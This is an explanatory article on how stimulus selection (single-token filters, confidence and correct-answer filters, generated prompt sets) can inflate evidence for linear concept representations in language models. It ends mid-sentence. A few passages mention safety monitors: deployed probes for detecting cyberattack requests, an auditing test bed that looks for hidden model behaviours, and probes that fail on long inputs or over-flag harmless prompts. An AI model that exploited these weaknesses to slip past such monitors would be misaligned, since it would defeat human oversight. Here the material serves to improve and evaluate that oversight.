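# Selection effects in the stimulus sets used to demonstrate linear concept representations

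## What does it mean to say that a model represents a concept linearly, and where do the stimuli come in?

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a language model represents a high-level concept, such as gender, tense or truth, as a direction in the space of vectors it computes with. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 papers that use the term from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. Most of the evidence comes from running a stimulus set (the words, word pairs or texts on which researchers take their measurements) through a model and looking for a straight-line pattern in the resulting vectors. Whether the pattern also holds for other words and texts depends a good deal on how the stimuli were selected.

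### From a text to the next word

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Between input and output sits a stack of layers. Each layer turns a list of vectors, one per token, into a new list, and researchers call these intermediate vectors activations or hidden states. At the last layer, one vector determines the prediction. This is the context embedding, λ(x) for a text x. The model also holds a fixed vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector. The inner product of the two is the token's score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

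P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The notation comes from *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023). Much of the later work cites that paper's formal treatment.

Take the text "Long live the". The model gives "king" one probability and "queen" another. Dividing the second by the first cancels the constant that makes all the probabilities sum to one, and taking the logarithm leaves

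log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

So the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are exactly linear in the context embedding. The softmax formula makes this true of any two tokens, including "table" and "seven", so it isn't a discovery about gender. A claim about gender also requires that the vector differences for "man" and "woman", "uncle" and "aunt", and similar pairs point the same way as the difference for "king" and "queen". That claim is about a collection of pairs, and someone has to choose which pairs to include.

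### Three claims under one name

Park and colleagues separate three things that people mean when they call a representation linear.

The oldest sense of linear representation is that word-pair differences are parallel. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took word vectors from an early neural language model and found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is very close to "queen". The arrow from "king" to "queen" is therefore nearly the same as the arrow from "man" to "woman". They tested 8,000 grammatical analogies (good is to better as rough is to what?) and got almost 40% right, where guessing gets a small fraction of a percent. They built those questions from 100 of the most frequent words in each grammatical category, so even this early result was about common words. Park and colleagues apply the idea to unembedding vectors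 using counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words meant to differ in only one concept. In the ideal case, every pair's difference is a positive multiple of a single vector, the concept direction.

Another claim is that a linear probe can recover the concept. A linear probe is a classifier with a weight vector w and an offset b, which researchers fit to labelled examples. Given an activation h, it computes w·h + b and classifies the concept as present when the result is above zero. For gender, the examples might be texts that lead up to a male noun and texts that lead up to a female one. Park and colleagues connect this claim to the parallel differences by proving that if all the pairs share a concept direction, that direction works as a probe for choosing between the two words of any pair, without fitting. A fitted probe, however, may also rely on other concepts that correlate with the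 target in its examples. In their example, the French texts in a collection are disproportionately about men, so a probe for French could use maleness as evidence of French. Its accuracy on similar texts would not reveal this.

The last claim, about steering, is that adding a suitable vector to the activations changes the concept in the output without changing unrelated concepts. Park and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 to write contexts in which the next word should be "king", then added increasing amounts of a male-to-female vector to the context embedding. With no intervention, the most probable word after "Long live the" is "king". At a strength of 0.2, "queen" is first and "king" is fifth. At 0.3, "king" is no longer in the top five, which now includes "lady", "woman" and "women".

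A gender probe's weights and a gender steering vector are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If one rewrites the activations so that the first coordinate is twice as large, the steering vector's first entry must also double, while the probe's first weight must halve to keep the score the same. Converting one object into the other requires an inner product, which defines angles and lengths. Park and colleagues choose an inner product that puts concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, at right angles, and they estimate it from the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. Their steering vector for gender is the concept direction multiplied by the inverse of that covariance matrix.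 Parallel word pairs therefore support a claim about steering only given this further assumption about geometry.

Safety work already depends on these tools. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the research behind probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *AuditBench* (2026), a test bed for methods of finding hidden behaviours in models, includes steering with an "honesty vector", the difference between activations under prompts that ask for honesty and prompts that ask for deception. Some probes are not linear, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports better accuracy from a small recurrent network than from the usual linear probe. But linear probes are the baseline, and Lee and colleagues list dozens of papers that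 give the hypothesis as their reason for using linear methods.

### How to compute a concept direction

The usual recipe is a difference of means. For n counterfactual pairs, subtract one word's vector from the other's in each pair and average:

concept direction = (1/n) Σ [γ(female word) − γ(male word)]

Suppose "king" is the vector (5, 1) and "queen" is (5, 4), "man" is (2, 1) and "woman" is (3, 3), and "uncle" is (3, 0) and "aunt" is (2, 4). Subtracting the male word from the female word in each pair gives (0, 3), (1, 2) and (−1, 4). No two of these differences are parallel, but all of them point in roughly the same direction as their mean, (0, 3). Subtracting the average of the male words from the average of the female words also gives (0, 3). The two methods always agree, so pairing "king" with "aunt" would not change the direction, only how widely the individual differences scatter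 around it. The second method also works on whole texts, which may have no natural pairs, by averaging the activations for each group and subtracting one average from the other.

Real pairs do not line up perfectly, so the test is whether they line up better than chance. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each pair, they computed the concept direction from all the other pairs, measured how far the left-out pair pointed along it, and compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. The counterfactual pairs were substantially better aligned for every concept except the one linking a thing to its part. Leaving a pair out ensures that it doesn't help define the direction it is tested against, but this doesn't correct for how the pairs were selected, and most came from an existing collection of analogies.

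### Naming what the claim is about

If the hypothesis means that *all* features are linear, experiments have already shown it to be false, because some models represent the days of the week as a circle. If it means that *some* features are linear, which Lee and colleagues say is how most papers use it, no counterexample can refute it, because any nonlinear feature can be treated as an exception.

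Their remedy is to make the claim about one case at a time. A claim of linear representation is testable, they argue, only when it names a model M, a layer or other location l, a feature f and an evaluation distribution D, meaning the population of inputs over which the claim should hold. Write h(x) for the activation of M at l on input x, and y(x) for the true value of the feature. Then M represents f linearly at l over D if there are a matrix W and an offset b such that

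E[ ℓ(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ] ≤ ε, for x from D

Here ℓ measures error and ε is the maximum error allowed. If ℓ counts each wrong classification as 1 and each right one as 0, the left side is the error rate. A king-and-queen version of the claim might specify LLaMA-2, its last layer, the gender of the noun that should come next, and all English Wikipedia sentences that continue with a gendered noun, with ε set to 5%. If the best linear classifier reaches only 80% accuracy on those sentences, the claim is false, and showing that a different feature is represented linearly would not make it true.

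The inequality covers what Lee and colleagues call the *formation* of a representation, meaning that the information is present and a linear map can extract it. A separate condition covers its *use*, and requires that intervening on h(x), for example by adding the male-to-female vector, changes the model's output in the corresponding way, from "king" to "queen". A probe with perfect accuracy establishes formation but not use, since the model's later layers may not use the information.

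Changing any of the four items can change whether a concept appears to be represented linearly. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling white stones from black, but reached 99% when researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours". The layer matters too. The mathematical results of Park and colleagues apply only to the last layer, whereas probing and steering experiments tend to find their clearest effects in the middle of the network, and this mismatch has no settled explanation.

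D is the part of the definition that matters most for stimuli. The inequality concerns an average over a whole population, but a researcher only has a sample. If the sample has fewer examples than dimensions, some linear map will usually fit any labels, so satisfying the inequality shows almost nothing. Naming D is also easier than choosing stimuli that resemble it. A study can name a broad population but measure a narrow one. If it names the narrow one instead, its claim can be testable and true but not very interesting. The definition gives no guidance on which populations are worth caring about.

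### How selection misleads

A selection effect is the difference between the result on the stimuli a study kept and the result on the population its claim is about, when the way of choosing the stimuli caused that difference. For a simple average it has an exact size. Let m(x) be the quantity of interest for stimulus x, such as how well a word pair lines up with a fixed direction, and let r(x) be the probability that the procedure keeps x. Then

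average over kept stimuli − average over D = Cov(r, m) / E[r]

The denominator is the retention rate, the share of candidates that are kept. The numerator is the covariance between being kept and scoring well. Discarding 90% of the candidates doesn't shift the average if the filter is unrelated to the score, but even a mild filter can shift it a lot if the two are related.

At worst, selection produces a false positive, a linear pattern where none exists. If the differences between random word pairs scatter evenly in all directions, and we keep only the pairs whose difference leans toward some chosen direction, the average of the remaining differences will point in that direction. With enough pairs, each difference will also line up with the average of the others, so even the leave-one-out test will give a good result. Statisticians call this circular analysis or double dipping, and *Ten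 common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the typical case as dividing or trimming a dataset by a criterion that is related to the outcome. Using data twice is not always an error, though. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to blanket bans on it and cites a narrower condition from Kriegeskorte and colleagues, that reuse is a problem when the test statistic would depend on the selection criterion even if there were no real effect. Keeping only words that form a single token also tends to select common words, so it may be less harmless by that standard than it looks.

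Perhaps more often, the pattern is real but the selection overstates its strength. Suppose there are 100 gender pairs, half with an alignment of 0.8 and half with 0.2, so the true average is 0.5. A filter that keeps 90% of the high-alignment pairs and 10% of the low-alignment pairs leaves 50 pairs with an average of 0.74. Gender does have a direction in this example, but a paper that reported 0.74 would overstate how closely words follow it. If the researchers also computed the direction from the surviving pairs, the filter would affect both the direction and the pairs used to measure alignment with it, and the formula above would no longer capture the full effect.

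The third possibility is that the measurement is sound and the result is correct for the stimuli, but researchers or their readers state it too broadly. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes for harmful requests trained on short inputs failed to generalize to long ones, which a deployed model receives all the time. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested linear probes on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, where they clearly beat a classifier that used only the words. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

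## How are the stimulus sets in the main studies built?

Researchers who test for a linear representation usually choose a concept, find words or texts that express it, and discard the ones they can't use. Some then apply a prediction filter, which keeps a stimulus only if the tested model's prediction is the expected one or is confident enough. Some also set part of the material aside for testing. Selection can bias the result at any of these steps. Most papers explain the steps well enough but don't report how many candidates each one removed.

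The choice of concept narrows the claim a study can support. Lee and colleagues compare two studies of gender. One looks at whether a vector takes "king" to "queen", and the other, by Templeton and colleagues, looks at gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question, and". A direction that works for royal titles may have little to do with assumptions about nurses' gender.

### Word pairs from an analogy test

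The 2023 study by Park and colleagues takes most of its material from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), the larger of the two analogy tests on which GloVe's scores differed widely. They describe 22 of their 27 concepts as BATS concepts, but according to their appendix, only 18 use BATS pairs. The pairs for country and capital come from a spreadsheet of world capitals, and ChatGPT-4 wrote the pairs for the other eight concepts: small to big, pronoun to possessive, lower to upper case, frequent to infrequent synonym ("bad" and "terrible"), and four pairs of languages. The counts in the appendix add up to 641 pairs, of which ChatGPT-4 wrote 228 (36%).

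Both words in every pair must be single tokens in LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000, because only tokens have unembedding vectors. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the unembedding vector γ(princess) does not exist, and any pair containing "princess" is excluded.

The number of pairs left after the filter varies a lot by concept. There are 63 pairs for singular and plural nouns, 47 for verbs and their past forms, 46 for English and French, 11 for gender, five for adjectives with "un-", and four for pronouns and their possessives. The median is 21. Park and colleagues do not give the number of pairs before the filter for any concept, so the retention rates are unknown.

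These counts matter for the leave-one-out test, which the study uses instead of a separate test set of word pairs. Each pronoun pair is tested against a direction that is the mean of three differences in a 4,096-dimensional space. For gender pairs, the direction is the mean of ten differences.

The number of concepts also overstates the number of separate findings. Six of the 27 link the same four verb forms ("add", "adds", "adding", "added") in every possible combination, and their differences add up:

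[γ(adds) − γ(add)] + [γ(added) − γ(adds)] = γ(added) − γ(add)

Apart from differences in which verbs survive the filter, three of the six verb directions determine the other three. Similarly, any two of the directions between French, German and Spanish determine the third. The 26 of 27 concepts that pass the test are therefore not 26 independent successes.

Some pairs differ in more than one way. The French "ami" and the German "Freund" differ in capitalization as well as language, because German capitalizes its nouns. Park and colleagues noticed that their upper-case direction overlaps with most of the language directions, and suggest different capitalization rules as a possible reason. Another problem is that the French words "bas" and "est" are also pieces of English words such as "basalt" and "estuary", so their vectors have to represent several meanings. The researchers could not avoid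 this, and say it adds a lot of noise. That noise should make pairs line up less well, but most concepts still passed.

### The texts for probing and steering

Park and colleagues used what they describe as random contexts from Wikipedia to test whether a concept direction also works as a linear probe. According to the appendix, they first took word pairs such as "house" and "maison" from a bilingual dictionary called word2word, keeping a pair only if each word was the other's top translation and both were single tokens. They then sampled only Wikipedia passages that stop just before one of those words, which gave them between 205 and 278 passages for each side of each comparison.

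The condition applies to the text, so a passage that stops before "maison" stays in the set whatever LLaMA-2 would have predicted there. This is a milder form of selection than filtering by the model's predictions. It still leaves out every position where the next word is a rare one that the model splits into several tokens, or one with no direct equivalent in the other language.

A bigger limit is that the passages differ only in language. The authors tried all 27 concept directions on them, and the gender direction, as expected, did not separate the French passages from the Spanish ones. This shows that the gender direction does not detect language, but these passages cannot be used to test whether it detects gender in a text.

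For steering, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write texts that lead up to "king" and kept only those for which "king" was LLaMA-2's most probable next word. Fifteen remained, including "Arthur was a legendary" and "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the". They do not say how many texts ChatGPT-4 wrote.

They then added each of the 27 directions to these 15 context embeddings and recorded the log-odds of "queen" over "king", which measures gender, and of "King" over "king", which measures capitalization. For the other 25 concepts, the experiment can show that steering doesn't disturb gender or capitalization, but not that it produces the intended change. The evidence that a direction steers its *own* concept therefore covers only two concepts and 15 sentences, most of them about monarchs.

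### Starting from the model's own words

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) build their set in nearly the opposite order. They begin with tokens that the tested model produces, rather than with a list of words to check against the vocabulary. The model is Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with about 4 billion parameters. The concepts are three changes of verb form (to the third person, the "-ing" form and the past) and the change from English to French.

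They write contexts that usually come before a verb, such as "I don't want to", and collect every token that Gemma generates there under top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a set total probability. They then use Anthropic's Claude to identify the base form of each verb and generate its partners, such as "maintains" for "maintain" in the third-person concept. This gives a dictionary of more than 300 token pairs. They concede that it may miss some rare tokens but say, without giving a figure, that this does not significantly undermine the results.

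The texts are 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web pages. A context embedding is computed at the final layer for each of the first 256 tokens in a text, which gives up to 2.56 million candidate contexts.

The prediction filter then admits a context to the base group for a concept only if the model's three most probable next tokens are all base words in the dictionary and have a total probability of at least 0.7. The same rule applies to the target group, using target words. Suppose that after some text Gemma gives "go" a probability of 0.40, "see" 0.20 and "buy" 0.15. All three are base forms and their probabilities sum to 0.75, so the context counts as an example of the base form. If "buy" drops to 0.05, the sum is 0.65 and the context is excluded. It is also excluded if the third token is "the", however probable the first two are.

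Park and colleagues then divide the surviving contexts into a training set and a test set. They compute concept directions as differences of means on the training set and apply them to the test set. They do not report how many contexts survive or what proportion goes into each set. The number of surviving contexts matters for interpreting the results. If 1% of the contexts passed, the remaining 25,600 would be enough for a stable average, but that average would describe a small and unusual part of web text.

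The authors say that their training data comes from the natural distribution of C4 and not from specially constructed contexts. This is an improvement on 15 sentences from ChatGPT-4, but only the texts are naturally distributed, because the filter selects positions within them where the model is fairly sure that a certain kind of verb comes next. The test set passed the same filter, so good results on it don't show how well the findings hold in contexts that the filter excluded. One web page can also supply many neighbouring contexts, and the authors don't specify whether they kept contexts from the same page on the same side of the split.

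There is a good reason for the filter, given what the study is for. It compares two ways of steering, and it measures success by the share

P(target words) / [P(base words) + P(target words)]

Here each P is a sum over the words in the dictionary. If the model is about to write a comma, both sums are close to zero and the ratio means very little, so a filter that guarantees plenty of probability on the listed verbs suits this comparison. But the design of the stimuli doesn't support citing the same experiment as evidence about how language models represent tense in general.

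### Categories from WordNet

Both designs need pairs, but many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural counterpart in the way that "king" has "queen". For these concepts, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) uses WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Each entry, called a synset, is a set of synonyms that share one meaning. A category consists of all the words below a synset, so "dog" belongs to both "mammal" and "animal".

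The authors collect all noun and verb synsets, add plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms, and keep the categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This leaves 957 categories, 593 for nouns and 364 for verbs. Where they describe the filter, they don't give the number of categories they started with. Broad categories pass the threshold more easily than narrow ones, so the result is about fairly general concepts with common names. The threshold is also lower than it looks, because "dog", "dogs" and their capitalized forms count as four words. A category needs only 13 nouns with four forms each to pass.

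For each noun category, they fit a direction on 70% of the words and test it on the other 30%. They use a variant of linear discriminant analysis to find a direction along which the category's members lie close together and far from the rest of the vocabulary, then scale it so that a member should score about 1 and a random word about 0. The held-out words score near 1, but they score near 0 when the vectors are shuffled among the words, which destroys any link between vector and meaning. One weakness of splitting by word is that "dog" can be in the training set and "dogs" in the test set, unless all forms of a noun are kept together.

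In the same study, the structure of a stimulus set was enough to produce a result. Park and colleagues predicted that the step from a parent category to a child, such as from "animal" to "mammal", would be at right angles to the parent's own vector. The measurements matched this prediction, but they matched it just as well after shuffling, when the vectors meant nothing. This comparison revealed that the result was uninformative. Every word under "mammal" is also a word under "animal", and this overlap between the lists is enough to create the right angle. Park and colleagues then broke the overlap by drawing a separate random 70% of the words for each category. The right angle remained for the real vectors and disappeared for the shuffled ones.

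Other researchers select concepts from WordNet by the structure of its hierarchy. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) randomly samples 200 pairs of concepts in each subject area from those that share both a more general concept and a more specific one, because its theory concerns how models represent these shared concepts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses symmetric subtrees, in which the branches match. Both selection rules depend only on WordNet, so they can't favour concepts that the model happens to represent well, but they can restrict the claim to the more regular parts of the hierarchy.

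### Lists of facts, with a count of what was lost

Other stimulus sets are lists of names, each paired with a known fact. Gurnee and Tegmark, whose work Lee and colleagues include in their survey, found linear representations of the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books in LLaMA-2 and Pythia. Labeling a place takes no judgment because anyone can look up its coordinates, but researchers still choose which places and books to include.

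*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) reuses the place data from that work and, unusually, reports counts both before and after filtering. It studies chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia in five areas: places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. The organisms come from the WordNet study and the research topics from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of academic work. For people and organizations, the researchers had GPT-5 propose names and kept those with an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. This check removes invented names but doesn't make the list representative, and the examples in the paper (Lionel Messi, Tiger Woods, Toyota) are all very famous.

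To restrict the analysis to facts that a model is likely to know, they gave each model a multiple-choice question about every item, preceded by five worked examples, and kept the items it answered correctly. At the lowest level of the hierarchy, Llama 3.1 8B kept 25,037 of 27,971 places (90%) and 1,959 of 4,464 research topics (44%). Llama 3.2 3B kept 74% of the places and 29% of the topics. The filter therefore removed a much larger share of the topics than of the places, and it left each model with a different stimulus set. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model knows the fact, because the test question in their published prompt has five options, so blind guessing would get about one in five right.

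On the surviving items, they measure how well a linear relational embedding, a single affine map from a child's vector to its parent's, identifies the right parent. They separate training and test data more strictly than the other studies do. For places, they fit the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test on Asia and Africa, so the map has to work for regions not used to fit it. With Llama 3.1 8B, it finds the right parent for places 68% of the time. A standard linear classifier can't name a country it has never seen, so they let it train on some of the test data, but it still reaches only 55%.

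To compare models fairly, Sakata and colleagues repeat the measurement on only the items that pass the filter for all four models, which also gives a rough idea of what a tighter filter does. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy changes by no more than three percentage points in any area, but the success rate of steering falls in all five, including a drop from 0.35 to 0.12 for research topics. The smaller set also differs in other ways, such as its mix of items, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, but a tighter filter evidently doesn't always make the results look better.

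### Pairs of prompts

Much steering work uses contrastive prompts, pairs of texts written to differ in the concept of interest. Park and colleagues give the example of "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". In their 2023 framework, a pair qualifies only if the second text makes the target concept more probable without changing any concept that can vary independently of it. They say such pairs are hard to find in practice, so they derive their steering vectors from single words.

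Practical work is usually less strict. For example, the two kinds of prompt behind the honesty vector in *AuditBench* probably differ in tone and implied situation as well as in honesty. Lee and colleagues list similar work on sycophancy, refusal and political perspective. Prompts can express concepts that no word pair captures, and no single-token rule reduces their number. But most of the selection happens while a person or model is composing the prompts. This leaves no list of candidates to count, so a retention rate can cover only later filters.

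### The designs side by side

The table lists the main designs. "Missing" means that the retention rate cannot be computed because there is no starting number or no final number.

| Study and use | Source of stimuli | Who or what wrote them | Filters | Retention rate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, 2023, word pairs | BATS (18 concepts), list of capitals (1), ChatGPT-4 (8) | Compilers of the lists; ChatGPT-4 | Both words are single tokens | Missing; 641 pairs kept | 100,000 random word pairs |
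| Same study, probing | Wikipedia passages | Wikipedia's contributors | Next word is a single token with a mutual top translation | Missing; 205 to 278 passages per group | Directions for other concepts |
| Same study, steering | Sentence openings | ChatGPT-4 | "king" is the top prediction | Missing; 15 kept | Directions for other concepts |
| Park and colleagues, 2024, categories | WordNet | WordNet's compilers | At least 50 words in the model's vocabulary | Missing; 957 categories kept | Shuffled vectors; randomly chosen parents |
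| Park and colleagues, 2026, verb forms and translation | Tokens sampled from Gemma; 10,000 C4 texts | Gemma and Claude (pairs); authors of web pages (texts) | Top three tokens in one group, total probability at least 0.7 | Missing; up to 2.56 million candidates | Ordinary steering |
| Sakata and colleagues, 2026, hierarchies | Place lists, OpenAlex, WordNet, names from GPT-5 | Compilers of the databases; GPT-5 | Correct multiple-choice answer; Wikidata entry for people and organizations | 29% to 92% for the multiple-choice filter at the lowest level, depending on model and area | Linear classifier; averaged activations |

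Reporting the missing numbers would take only a line or two, because the code that applies a filter can also count what it removes. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which traces how models arrive at single predictions and doesn't deal with concept directions, documents its selection more fully. It uses three filters, fixed in advance, and gives a reason for two of them. For instance, the top prediction must have a probability of at least 0.30, so that there is a decision to explain. The paper set a target of 20 random examples per model and reports that the filters left only 11 for one model. It also includes some examples chosen because they are unusual, and labels them that way.

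## What happens when only contexts with the expected, confident prediction are kept?

A prediction filter sorts texts by what the tested model predicts next. At the last layer, that prediction depends only on the context embedding, so the filter also sorts the embeddings by their location in embedding space. If researchers keep only texts for which the model predicts "king" or "queen", and a probe then separates the two groups, some or all of the probe's success comes from the sorting.

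### Any two words give a perfect probe

Suppose we keep only the texts after which LLaMA-2's most probable next word is "king" or "queen". The log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), so this product is negative whenever "king" is the most probable next word and positive whenever "queen" is. The vector γ(queen) − γ(king) is therefore a linear probe that separates the two groups with 100% accuracy without any training. It will be just as accurate on new texts that pass the same filter, so testing on held-out texts does not correct for the selection. A probe fitted to the texts may be slightly less accurate, but a perfect one always exists.

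A confidence threshold also creates a gap between the groups. If the top word must have a probability of at least 0.7, the other word has at most 0.3, and the log-odds are at least log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in absolute value. A histogram of the log-odds would show two clusters with nothing between −0.85 and 0.85.

The softmax treats every pair of words alike, so texts that precede "king" and texts that precede "Tuesday" separate just as perfectly along γ(Tuesday) − γ(king).

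The result begins to depend on the model when one direction has to serve many pairs, because the softmax doesn't guarantee that a single vector will separate "king" from "queen" and also "uncle" from "aunt". But even several pairs are not enough if the test uses the same ones. Imagine a model whose whole vocabulary is "king", "queen", "uncle", "aunt", "man" and "woman", with unembedding vectors of length 1 that all lie at right angles to one another. Gender has no direction in this model, since the difference for each pair is at right angles to the difference for every other pair. Suppose that a text calling for "queen" has the context embedding 5γ(queen), and likewise for the other words. "Queen" then scores 5 and every other word scores 0, which gives "queen" a probability of 97%. Now build a probe from two of the pairs:

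w = [γ(queen) − γ(king)] + [γ(aunt) − γ(uncle)]

This probe gives +5 for texts where the expected word is "queen" or "aunt" and −5 where it is "king" or "uncle". It separates these two gender pairs perfectly, even though the model has no gender direction. It fails to separate "man" from "woman", a pair not used to build it, because it gives 0 for both.

If the pairs did share a direction, the probe would also work on "man" and "woman". Only a test on unseen pairs can distinguish a model of this kind from the six-word one. The leave-one-out test in the 2023 study by Park and colleagues does this, but with word vectors instead of texts. Their French and Spanish passages avoid the problem in another way, because each passage's label comes from its Wikipedia edition and doesn't depend on the model.

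All this holds exactly only at the last layer. Several nonlinear steps come between a middle layer and the prediction, so if a linear probe on a middle layer separates "king" texts from "queen" texts, that is a finding about the model, even for a single pair of words.

### What the 0.7 rule removes

The 0.7 rule in the 2026 study by Park and colleagues requires the three most probable next tokens to be all base words or all target words, with a total probability of at least 0.7. They measure steering success by the concept probability of a context, q = T / (B + T), where B is the total probability of all the base words in their dictionary and T is that of all the target words.

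A context qualifies for the target group only if T is at least 0.7. Since B + T cannot exceed 1, the concept probability q is at least as large as T, so it is also at least 0.7. By the same reasoning, q is at most 0.3 in the base group, so no context with q between 0.3 and 0.7 is kept.

Some of the contexts in that range are good examples of the concept. After "Every summer they", a model might give "go" a probability of 0.45 and "went" 0.40. A verb is very likely to come next, and the text leaves its tense open, but the rule removes the context because q is 0.47. The rule also removes contexts in which the concept is clear but a verb is unlikely. With T = 0.19 and B = 0.01, q is 0.95, but the verbs have a combined probability of only 0.20.

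The label also becomes a function of the vector under study. Given the context embedding, the unembedding vectors and the dictionary of verbs, anyone can compute whether a context belongs to the base group, the target group or neither, without looking at the text. If a web page continues with "walk" where Gemma confidently predicts "walks" and other third-person forms, the context goes into the third-person group and the mismatch isn't recorded as an error. Probe accuracy on such data therefore measures how well a flat boundary matches the model's own predictions in contexts where they are confident. It can't show whether the model represents the grammar of the text correctly.

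The result is still not trivial, because the softmax does not force one direction to work for all the pairs in the dictionary. Park and colleagues found that difference-of-means directions separated the base and target contexts in their test set for every concept. But they describe splitting the data by context, not by verb, so a verb in the test set can also be in the training set. The probes may therefore work only for the words used to build them, as in the six-word model.

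They do not present the separation as proof of a general tense direction either. Their theory assumes that one already has a good probe, for which the log-odds of the concept are linear in the context embedding *everywhere*. They call this requirement stringent, say that it is not guaranteed away from the training data, and report that their steering paths, which run through the middle range that the filter removed, do not satisfy it exactly.

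### How much accuracy can a filter add?

Suppose the labels come from outside the model and a probe gives each text a score. Within each class, scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is +1 for the target class and −1 for the base class. A threshold at zero classifies 84.1% of texts correctly.

Now keep only the texts whose score is beyond 1 in size. Half of the target class scores above +1, and 2.3% of it scores below −1. The base class mirrors this, so the filter keeps 52.3% of all texts, and the accuracy on them is

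0.500 / (0.500 + 0.023) = 95.6%

Filtering also increases the distance between the class averages from 2 to 3.3. In a histogram of all the texts, the two classes merge into a single flat-topped hump, while the filtered texts form two groups separated by a gap. A reader who saw only the filtered histogram would conclude that the concept is binary.

The table compares this rule with others. In the last two columns, the classes have the same mean, so the score contains no information about the concept.

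| Rule | Kept, means ±1 | Accuracy, means ±1 | Kept, equal means | Accuracy, equal means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 84.1% | 100% | 50% |
| Score beyond 0.5 in size | 75.8% | 91.2% | 61.7% | 50% |
| Score beyond 1 in size | 52.3% | 95.6% | 31.7% | 50% |
| Score beyond 2 in size | 16.0% | 99.2% | 4.6% | 50% |
| Score on the expected side of zero | 84.1% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Filtering on confidence alone can make a weak pattern look strong, but it can't create one. Requiring the *expected* prediction is more dangerous because it discards every text that would have been an error, so accuracy is perfect even when the score is pure noise. The only remaining evidence is the share of texts kept, which is 50% when the score is useless and 84% when it is fairly good.

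Results in real studies are usually less extreme than those in the table, because the studies filter on the model's prediction and then test a probe's score, and the two only partly agree. The more closely they agree, the closer the results are to the table's. For a single word pair at the last layer, the prediction and the score are the same quantity.

Some probe studies keep only examples for which the model makes the expected prediction. In its spam-detection task, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) keeps a spam email only if the tested model, when asked directly, leans towards "spam", and a legitimate email only if the model leans the other way. The purpose is to measure how well a probe detects a concept without counting the model's own mistakes against the probe. This is reasonable, but the resulting accuracy applies only to emails that the model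 already classifies correctly, and a probe in a working spam filter would also encounter emails that the model misclassifies. The paper also suggests making the dataset cleaner by dropping emails on which the model is unsure, which would probably raise the measured accuracy without improving the probe.

Reporting results before and after filtering takes little space. *STaD* (2026), which is about designing test tasks for language models rather than linear structure, does this for three benchmarks. On two of them, accuracy rises by just over two percentage points after filtering. On the third, Math-Hard, it rises from 36.6% of 1,324 questions to 46.4% of the 773 retained, which implies that the model answered 23% of the removed questions correctly. The paper attributes this to ambiguity or noise in the removed questions, not to their being systematically harder. The accuracy figures alone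 can't confirm that explanation, because removing harder questions would produce the same rise.

### Keeping only the facts a model gets right

Studies of factual knowledge often filter on correct answers. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a single linear map per relation can replace much of what a model computes when it recalls a fact. In "Miles Davis plays the", the subject is "Miles Davis", the relation is playing an instrument, and the object is "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state at the last token of the subject, at some middle layer, and let o be the last-layer state from which the model predicts "trumpet". Everything in between is a complicated function, o = F(s). A linear relational embedding replaces it with an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector:

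LRE(s) = βWs + b

To find W, the researchers take eight example subjects and compute the Jacobian of F at each one, a matrix showing how much each entry of o changes in response to a small change in each entry of s. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of F(s) − Ws. Both come from the model's computation, not from training the map to give correct answers. The averaged Jacobian underestimates how strongly o responds to a change of subject, and the number β compensates for this. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they set β to 2.25, which raised the map's average agreement with the model from 43% (with β = 1) to 59%.

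They score each map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map's most probable token is the same as the model's. Causality tests whether the map also works in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they take the last-layer state o′ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and compute the change in the subject that should produce it:

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

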